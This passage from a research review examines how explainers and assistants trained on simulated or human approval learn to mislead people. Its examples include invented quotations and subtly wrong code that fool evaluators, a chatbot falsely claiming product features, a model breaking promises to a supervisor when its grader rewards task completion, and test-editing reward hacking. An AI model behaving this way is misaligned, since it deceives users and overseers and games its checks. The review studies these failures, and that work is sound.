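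*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a way to guard against this exploitation. Its method repeatedly trains the model that will learn from the reward, looks for where that model gains most from errors in the reward, and adjusts the reward to remove them. For an explainer, this would mean fixing the simulated reader where the explainer can fool it. This still requires some evidence from people to find where the simulated reader differs from them.

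### More realistic readers

If a simulated reader has too much knowledge, it can be replaced with a weaker model, much as GEN-U used readers smaller than the model that wrote the rationales. However, a weak model can be just as unlike a person as a strong one. Wang and Hu's smallest model rejected every answer. LACIE's solution of hiding the answer works when the reader only has to judge the tone, but a clinician needs to see the diagnosis to check it against the scan.

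Another approach is to train the simulated reader on records of human behaviour. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this produces a better assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant in the same way and changed only the model that played the user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots. Other language models judged the conversations to provide the reward.

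The researchers then asked 283 people to use the assistants and say which they preferred. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original assistant 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points), so this training made no measurable difference. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original 58.1% of the time and to the role-play version 57.3% of the time (±3.8 points for both).

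Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing user more realistic. The table shows how often other language models rated each trained assistant above the original on a benchmark of real requests.

| User during training | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% |
| Role-play that starts from a real person's message | 59.9% |
| Role-play with varied personalities | 61.3% |
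| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 68.4% |

Variety helped, but less than human data did. Using a larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, while using a larger fine-tuned model raised the win rate to 75.0%.

These results measure which assistant people or models prefer, but the preferred assistant may not be the one that helps people decide. The fine-tuned user also gave no significant advantage over role-play on mathematics and coding, where answers are usually right or wrong. So we can't assume that training with a simulated reader fine-tuned on chat messages would produce a better explainer for medical diagnosis.

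It is also unclear how to recognize a good simulated reader before training with it. In *OdysSim* (2026), a small model trained on human behaviour reacts to an AI agent almost as real people do, while some of the most capable commercial assistants are among the least realistic. But UserLM-8B, whose recipe Suh and colleagues used for their fine-tuned user, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, far below the best ordinary models. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train simulated users until a judge finds their messages hard to tell from a real person's. However, the judge is also a language model, and the Othello players show that a model can write like a person without behaving like one.

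Using several simulated readers makes it harder for an explainer to exploit the quirks of any one. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests its agents on a panel of nine simulated users, but warns that models from different developers may share the same biases. It doesn't test whether the results carry over to people.

Plain simulated users sometimes work. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a training system called UserRL in which a mid-sized model surpassed commercial ones, and tests with people confirmed the result. LACIE and the work of Band and colleagues also carried over to people, at least in small or artificial tests. In both, the reader mainly had to recognize how confident a text sounded, which language models and people may do similarly. HD-RL's task depended more on what people know and notice, and there the simulated reader was a poor substitute. This difference between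 the tasks may explain the different results, but with so few experiments that is only a guess.

### Checking the training on people

Band and colleagues chose their final model by its calibration error with Claude as the reader, and Joshi and colleagues chose theirs by GEN-U. In both projects, people tested the model only after this choice. If the simulated reader had misdirected the training, the researchers would have found out too late to correct it.

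Earlier checks would need few human decisions compared with the number of readings in training. As calculated above, detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 360 independent decisions per group. Ten checks during training, each comparing the latest explainer with the original, would take 7,200 decisions, less than 1% of the 768,000 readings in Band and colleagues' training. If the simulated reader's scores kept rising while people's accuracy didn't, the developer could stop the training or use the new decisions to correct the simulated reader.

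If each of the ten checks has a 5% risk of wrongly showing an improvement, the risk that at least one will do so is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if the explainer never improves. A developer who keeps whichever version did best with people should therefore test it again on new people.

Between these checks, developers can test the explainer on a simulated reader not used in training. Suh and colleagues did this with their assistants. Those trained with role-playing users did much worse with the fine-tuned user, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also did well with role-playing ones. These findings matched the results with people, and the test cost far less, but it can't reveal an error that both simulated readers share.

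## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for approval?

Training can go wrong even with feedback from real people if they report only whether they approve of an output. A model can earn more approval by giving better answers or by making its answers look better, and when people struggle to tell the difference, it may more easily learn to make them look better. Most of the ratings discussed earlier were for explanations from models that weren't trained to get high ratings, so we can't use them to judge how serious this problem becomes.

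### Correctness, approval and the learned reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities:

- True correctness is what the developer wants, such as whether a program works. Measuring it can take several experts with no time limit.
- Human approval is whether one person, often in a hurry, judges the output to be correct.
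- The learned reward is an automatic imitation of human approval. It is the only one of the three that training uses.

*Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two sources of error in such rewards. Label error occurs when people misjudge an output, and generalisation error occurs when the reward model mispredicts what people would think of it. A model that exploits generalisation error often produces text that people immediately reject. For example, Wen and colleagues mention a summarizer that scored well on an automatic measure but wrote barely readable summaries. Label error is harder to notice, because the people who check the finished model tend to make the same mistakes as the people who supplied the feedback.

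A short calculation shows why approval can rise without correctness. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that people approve, and f the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Then

approval = ct + (1 − c)f

The numbers in this table are invented. People start by approving 70% of correct outputs and 45% of wrong ones.

| Change to the model | Correct outputs | Approval | Mistaken judgments |
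|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 points more of its outputs are correct | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| People approve 10 points more of its wrong outputs | 50% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| People approve 10 points more of all its outputs | 50% | 67.5% | 37.5% |

People approve correct outputs only 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so a 10-point gain in correctness raises approval by only 2.5 points. If the model instead made every output convincing enough that people approved it 10 points more often, approval would rise by 10 points, four times as much. A model that was always right would get only 70% approval. If people could tell right from wrong perfectly, the approval rate would equal the share of outputs that are correct, and the model could raise it only by being right more often.

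### Training on approval in two tasks

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. In a reading task, one model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another model wrote Python programs that counted as correct if they passed every available test (34 per problem on average). Both models had about seven billion parameters and learned through PPO.

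The researchers used three rewards. One reward model for the reading task learned from 8,525 evaluations of arguments about the same kind of question. Another learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' replies.

There weren't enough human judgments to fit a reward model for programming. In a pilot, people evaluating programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest available tests and 0 otherwise. This crude rule correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, almost as well as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

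New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned between $1 and $9 per judgment, depending on whether they were right and how confident they said they were.

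Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

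The percentages for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare like with like.

If we assume correctness didn't change, we can estimate that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Approving more outputs raises the error rate if they are wrong and lowers it if they are right, so the increase in approved wrong outputs is half the sum of the rises in approval and error rate. With the task-specific reward, that is (6.0 + 15.6) / 2, or about 11% of all outputs. It is about 8% with the Chatbot Arena reward and 14% in programming. Approved right outputs changed by −5%, +1% and 0%, respectively.

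The reading task also measures team performance, since the evaluators had to pick the right answer with the AI's help. Training with the task-specific reward lowered their accuracy from 57.1% to 41.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing, though an answer of "unsure" counts as rejecting the AI's answer.

Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the drop. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the set-up, which is too many for the drop to be due to a few gullible people.

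Readers were also more likely to say they were certain that a wrong answer was right. The programmers' statements of confidence are harder to interpret because their payments, like the simple payment rule discussed earlier, encouraged exaggeration. Someone who was completely unsure could expect $5 for claiming certainty but only $2 for admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues chose this scheme to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against treating the answers as real probabilities.

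As a control, the researchers rewarded models for true correctness instead of approval. Correctness improved, and people approved wrong outputs much less often than after approval training. But on the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing and left people unsure, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer. In the HD-RL trial, the explainer that learned from its own accuracy had a similar weakness.

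### How the trained models misled people

Before training, the reading model invented evidence, but people often noticed that it was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, the fake evidence was more convincing. In an argument about open-access journals, the model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also quoted real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer, which can mislead even a reader who checks them against the passage.

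The trained model's arguments were more consistent too. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained model still made errors in causal reasoning, but they were harder to notice.

On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the original model's program.

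The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people had to rely on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In both tasks, training removed clues that people used to catch errors.

Software may not catch these errors either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot flawed programs. It was almost perfect when the programs came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed ones, but it did little better than guessing when they came from the approval-trained model.

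### Objections to the experiment

The models were small and are now old. A stronger model might answer correctly more often and so have fewer occasions to bluff, but it might also bluff more convincingly. This experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

The time limit was also tight, since a passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words and takes most people about 15 minutes to read. With more time, evaluators might have caught many of the new errors, but the limit doesn't explain why they got worse, because it was the same before and after training.

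The most serious objection comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the code and found that neither model in the reading task had the information it needed. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage. According to GPT-4o, more than 86% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough to determine the answer. In their reproduction, the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter.

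If neither model can tell which answer is right, training can only reward arguments that sound plausible. Chandna and colleagues therefore gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training on the Chatbot Arena-style reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They report no reward hacking even then, but they define it as the reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition excludes a model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported.

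The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't test the results on people. Their improved model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and we don't know whether its arguments on those questions would mislead readers more than before. In programming, the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

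*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents. The raters' lack of time is a reasonable defence of hiding the passage from the reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding most of it from the model in training, which then had little chance of earning approval honestly.

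The original experiment is therefore good evidence that approval training can teach a model to mislead people, but poor evidence of how often this happens in a well-built system. The rerun suggests that a similar reward can teach accuracy when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it. Many explanations fall between these two cases, because people most want advice on questions they can't easily check.

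Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say it has already appeared in production systems trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports the pattern in a separate experiment. RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a shopping benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague hedging, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

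### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that approval rewards fail partly because people give feedback too early. A customer who has just talked to a shopping chatbot can only rate the purchase they expect to make, and the chatbot has shaped that expectation. The researchers propose showing people the consequences before asking for feedback. Because waiting for real consequences can be slow or harmful, they use a language model to simulate them.

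The theory compares two ways of valuing a conversation. U is how well things turn out for the person.

foresight value = expected U, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U, given what the simulator believes about the world

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the person too optimistic. If the simulator never sees the conversation, the chatbot can't bias the simulator this way, and can raise the hindsight value only by influencing what the person does. An inaccurate simulator will still reward some bad advice.

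Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings feedback closer to what people would say if they could see every consequence. Suppose each later step matters γ times as much as the one before, and a single step can be worth anything from r_min to r_max. If people see N steps ahead, the consequences they miss can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

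With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, this limit is 9 when people see no later steps, 1.1 when they see 20 and 0.05 when they see 50. The proof assumes that people judge what they see by its actual value to them, apart from random mistakes. It doesn't cover consequences that stay hidden no matter how long people wait.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers choosing between three products. The chatbot could see every product's price and features, while customers had to ask about the features. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Customers scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid.

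Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and gave feedback by choosing which of two shops had served it better. One chatbot learned from choices made right after the conversation, and another from choices made after the customer found out whether the product met the requirement, a setup called partial hindsight. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B trained with PPO, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

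| Feedback during training | Satisfaction rating | Customer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, ratings rose but customers' scores fell. For instance, the chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The same pattern appeared when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Immediate feedback also hurt performance outside the training task, lowering another model's accuracy from 57% to 50% on questions from HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers. With hindsight feedback, that model's accuracy was 58%.

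The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama 3 8B.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who chose to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots, but customers of the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Those customers' immediate ratings were not significantly related to their scores, whereas ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot were.

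The experiment covered only ten shopping scenarios, and people could only choose from a few fixed questions and read prewritten replies. It also didn't include an untrained chatbot, so we can't tell how much harm the immediate feedback added for these shoppers.

A language model gave all the training feedback, so both chatbots learned from simulated approval. Liang and colleagues checked the language model on ten scenarios, and its choice matched the majority of 30 people every time. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in 20.

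### When hindsight doesn't help

Hindsight can correct only the mistakes it reveals. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it.

The customer would then learn that the racks were adjustable and be satisfied, without finding out about the cheaper machine. The customer's score is 770/950, or 0.81, so they lost about a fifth of the possible value, and their feedback did nothing to correct the chatbot. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, though the claim that only A was suitable was also false. Oracle hindsight, the other version of their method, would prevent this by revealing the facts about every option.

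In medicine, a clinician's decision often determines which outcomes are observed. If an explanation persuades the clinician to do a biopsy, the result will show whether the advice was right. If it persuades the clinician to skip the biopsy, a missed tumour may go undetected for years. Feedback collected after a few months would penalize unnecessary biopsies more reliably than missed cancers, and a model trained on it could learn to give explanations that are too reassuring.

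Simulation alone doesn't solve this problem. The shop's simulator could look up whether a television had 8K resolution, but no language model can look up whether a new patient has cancer. Developers could train on old cases with known outcomes, but then they could use a decision reward and wouldn't need anyone's approval. Hindsight feedback therefore seems most useful when people can recognize a good outcome but can't write a formula to score it, as with a holiday or a choice of course.

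### Learning to follow the grader

The models in these experiments may simply have picked up habits that earned reward, such as quoting statistics. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader (whatever process scores its outputs) rewards, and providing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

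Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are swapped.
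2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what each party prefers, so the model can't learn which one to follow by imitating an example.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each used a particular style, f.

The grader gap is

rate of f when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the preferences are swapped

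A large positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew as training went on, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

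Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents describe | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

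The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. Another experiment used a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks, which the model learned to pass by editing the tests. That training raised the model's average grader gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 points.

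Højmark and colleagues caution that the o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on fake documents could also change the model in ways they didn't intend. As a check, they trained three models, each to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

The o3 run didn't train a model on approval, and none of the tests involved explaining anything to a person. But the finding also matters for decision rewards, because they too come from a grader, which in HD-RL is the response model rather than the readers. An explainer that had learned to follow its grader would write whatever the response model scored highly, even when it had reason to expect the explanation to lead real readers to worse decisions.

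The same method could test whether an explainer writes cues to score well with the response model, even when other cues would help readers more. One copy of the explainer would train on documents in which the response model scores confident cues higher but readers decide better with cautious ones. The other copy would train on documents in which the reverse is true. If each copy wrote the kind of cue described as scoring higher, the explainer would be putting its score ahead of readers' decisions.

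## Can an explanation raise accuracy and still serve its reader badly?

Rewarding an explainer when its readers decide correctly removes much of the incentive to please them, because an explanation that wins approval for a wrong answer lowers the reward. But since the reward depends only on the decision, an explainer can also earn it by pushing readers towards the right answer without informing them, or by giving false reasons for the AI's recommendation. It can also do so much of the task that readers lose the skill to do it themselves.

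### Steering people with a model of their reactions

Anyone who can predict how people react to an explanation can choose explanations that lead people to a particular answer, right or wrong. Li and Yin (2024) tried both in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their participants judged whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a short text was biased or toxic. An AI gave them a recommendation and scores for how much each fact or word supposedly counted for or against it.

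For each task, the researchers first recorded 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people. They fitted a small neural network to these decisions, and it predicted 65% to 79% of them correctly. To create a new explanation, they started with random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The scores also had to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, but they didn't have to reflect how the AI had reached it.

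In the harmful version, the explanations pushed readers toward decisions that depended on the person's group, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. On the income and reoffending tasks, they significantly widened the gap between groups in false positives, such as predicting that someone will reoffend when they won't, compared with ordinary explanations from SHAP and a similar method called LIME. On the biased-text task they widened the gap in false negatives, and on the toxicity task the evidence was weaker.

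In the helpful version, the researchers changed only the target, to a best guess that combined the AI's recommendation with people's unaided judgment. Readers were significantly more accurate than with SHAP or LIME on every task except toxicity, where they were already right over 80% of the time. This comparison is less reliable than the harmful one because the researchers recruited the helpful group later. No group saw the AI's recommendation alone, so some of the gain may come from avoiding unhelpful SHAP or LIME explanations.

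People rated the manipulated explanations about the same as the ordinary ones for transparency, usefulness and trust, whether the manipulation helped or harmed. These ratings don't directly measure whether people noticed anything wrong, but they suggest that user complaints wouldn't reveal the problem. The attack also needed less data than HD-RL, using about 1,200 recorded decisions for the reoffending task compared with HD-RL's 21,263.

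### When the target is the AI's own answer

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, steered people towards whatever the AI recommended. Participants traded a stock for 60 simulated days, starting with three million yen. Each day they placed an order, saw an AI's price forecast with some explanations, and could then change the order. The explanations were drawn from three heatmaps and six sentences, which allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. X-Selector predicted how people would trade after seeing each combination and showed the one predicted to bring them closest to the trade the AI recommended.

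The researchers ran the test on two periods of past prices. In one, the AI's forecasts were right 75.0% of the time. X-Selector brought most people's trades closer to the AI's, and its users generally ended up with more money than people who saw all the explanations or only those for the most likely forecast. In the other period, the AI was right 33.3% of the time, no better than guessing among three options. X-Selector didn't bring people's trades closer to the AI's, and its users did worse than people who saw all the explanations.

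Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that people noticed the AI was unreliable and ignored the guidance, which would be reassuring. The model of users may instead have predicted badly, since its predictions correlated with people's trades at only 0.43. Fewer than 40 people used X-Selector in each period, all trading the same stock, and the paper compares their results without significance tests.

A simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose people decide correctly in a share h of cases on their own, the target is right in a share g, and steering settles the decision in a share s of cases regardless of whether the target is right. Then

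team accuracy = h + s(g − h)

Steering moves a team's accuracy toward the target's, even when the target is less accurate than the reader. If readers are right 70% of the time, the target is right 80% of the time and steering works half the time, the team scores 75%. If the same system moves to a hospital where its target is right only 60% of the time, the team scores 65%, which is worse than the 70% readers would score without help.

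### Is it acceptable to steer people towards the truth?

Shu and colleagues criticize both systems for seeking a particular response instead of clarifying the truth. HD-RL's reward for correct decisions is an improvement, but it applies only during training. In use, the cues will mislead readers whenever the explainer's best guess is wrong, unless readers find something in the text that contradicts it.

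Fukuchi and Yamada defend steering by appealing to libertarian paternalism, the idea of influencing people's choices for the better while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Every explanation is also selective, and it would be odd to object to a doctor pointing at a fracture and leaving out the rest of the scan.

An explanation should still influence readers after they learn how it was produced. A clinician who learns that software picked out a fracture because seeing it would change their mind can still look at the bone, but a reader who learns that Li and Yin's scores began as random numbers has no reason to pay attention to them.

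By this standard, hiding the AI's verdict can serve readers worse than showing it, because people can discount an open recommendation with a stated confidence more easily than a hint. X-Selector never displayed the trade it was steering people towards, because the researchers wanted to leave the decision to the person. HD-RL's cues can also hint at a verdict without stating it. Showing the verdict beside the cues would be more honest, though more people might then follow it without checking.

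A developer can also change the reward by penalizing overreliance more heavily, as LACIE does. This makes indiscriminate persuasion less rewarding, but readers may then reject more good advice. Fukuchi and Yamada propose weakening the guidance and giving a more neutral set of explanations when the AI is less accurate. In their preliminary experiment, showing all the explanations worked better than showing only those for the most likely forecast when the AI was unreliable, but worse when it was reliable. The developer therefore has to know how accurate the AI currently is, which Fukuchi and Yamada knew because they were using past prices.

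### Good decisions for false reasons

Li and Yin's helpful explanations improved decisions while misreporting why the AI had made its recommendations, so an explanation can earn a reward for better decisions without being faithful. A false reason can even earn a higher reward than the true one. For example, the model discussed earlier that detects pneumonia from a mark left by portable X-ray machines might be right on 80% of scans, while a clinician alone is right on 70%. A convincing but false medical reason could lead the clinician to accept every recommendation, for 80% accuracy. If naming the mark makes the clinician ignore the model altogether, accuracy is 70%. The false reason would then earn the higher reward, but the model's accuracy would collapse if the hospital started using portable machines for healthier patients.

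The best reply is that many decisions, like the earlier one about the hairline fracture, don't depend on the model's reasons. HD-RL's cues also describe the text rather than the explainer's reasoning. A designer can avoid misleading people by presenting such material as evidence to check instead of as the reason for the AI's answer.

A team needs faithful explanations when someone has to judge the model as well as the case. An engineer looking for a flaw needs to know what the model relied on, and so does a clinician deciding whether to trust it with a new kind of patient. People affected by a decision need to know this too. If a bank's model rejects an applicant because of their postcode but the explanation cites their income, the applicant may spend a year trying to fix the wrong thing.

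### How faithful does an explanation have to be?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how unfaithful explanations affect people's ability to predict an AI. The study showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether one short stretch of each curve contained a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys appeared elsewhere by chance, so people needed a heatmap explanation to find the right stretch. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area fell on that stretch.

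Everyone made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the correct stretch | AI's answer predicted correctly | People who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People given explanations that were 70% correct performed close to guessing, and less correct explanations did little further harm. Reducing correctness from 100% to 85% could have changed people's accuracy by anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so the experiment doesn't show whether small errors matter. People's ratings of their own understanding did little to reveal the harm. When explanations were 70% correct, 40% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when explanations were fully correct.

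Even with perfectly faithful heatmaps, 28 of the 51 people predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 answers correctly. Of the 23 who did better, only 12 could name the rule. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule but couldn't put it into words, while others may have learned to use the heatmap without learning what the AI was doing.

The task was deliberately abstract, so people couldn't use their own knowledge to notice a misplaced heatmap, as a radiologist might. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiment measured how well people understood the AI but not how well they made decisions when it was wrong. Baer and colleagues point out that an explanation can be right about the model and wrong about the task, as in the X-ray example, and propose varying these two kinds of correctness separately.

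### Rewarding explanations that predict the model

One way to train for faithfulness is to reward explanations that help an observer predict what the model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but an accurate explanation of it would be useful because it shows which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

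*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) turns this idea into a training method. A model answers a question and a changed version of it. A second model, the observer, reads the reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to the changed version. Training reinforces reasoning that leads to correct predictions. A fair score also has to subtract how well the observer predicts without an explanation, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does. By this measure, models' explanations of their own behaviour helped observers across seven domains.

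*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to explain their unusual behaviour and mistakes, then tested the explanations on five observer models of different strengths. The trained explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones worse at predicting. The explanations made confident, specific claims about what would have changed the model's behaviour, and many of these claims were wrong. A developer who tested only with a weak observer would have concluded that the training worked.

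This reward also requires a lot of extra testing. In a training run the size of HD-RL's, testing each explanation on ten changed versions of its text would take 11,300 extra answers from the model and about 270,000 predictions from the observer. The developer would also have to combine this reward with a decision reward, because an explanation that helps people predict a model does not always help them decide. In the X-ray example the two rewards conflict, so the developer would have to accept less accurate decisions now so that clinicians know when the model will fail.

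### Better decisions today, weaker skills later

Even a faithful explanation can leave people performing worse once the AI is gone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems with or without a chatbot that had the answers. They then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments (585 people), those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone solved 77%.

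The harm was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. The two groups had scored about the same on an earlier test. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the drop. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people's later skill was more closely linked to how much they kept reasoning independently than to how often they asked for help.

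These experiments lasted only minutes. Losing skill can hurt a human-AI team because the team relies on the person to catch the AI's errors, whereas forgetting fractions may not matter to people who always have a calculator. In the invented scan example, suppose the clinician with the discriminating explanation lost skill over time and came to follow 50% of wrong recommendations instead of 30%. The team's accuracy would fall from 86% to 82%. A reward computed from the current decision can't reflect this loss, because it happens on later cases.

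### Training tutors not to give the answer away

Research on AI tutors has made the most progress in rewarding what people learn. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor another model that played a mathematics student. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times. Other models judged whether the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful in some other way. The reward was

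reward = share of the student's answers that were correct − λ × (1 if any judge rejected the conversation, otherwise 0)

The tutor learned with GRPO from eight conversations per problem. The table shows how the penalty λ affected the results.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
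| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the student the answer or leave only a trivial last step, such as "2+3=?". Raising the penalty weight λ to 0.75 nearly eliminated this behavior but lowered immediate success by about 11 points.

The simulated student in this table was retested on the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so it could copy the answer. Its success therefore doesn't show that it could later solve problems unaided. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning properly requires a delayed test on new problems, and that they haven't tried the tutor with real students.

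Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. The student now gets a new problem that needs the same method, and sees its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's. The reward is based on

learning gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

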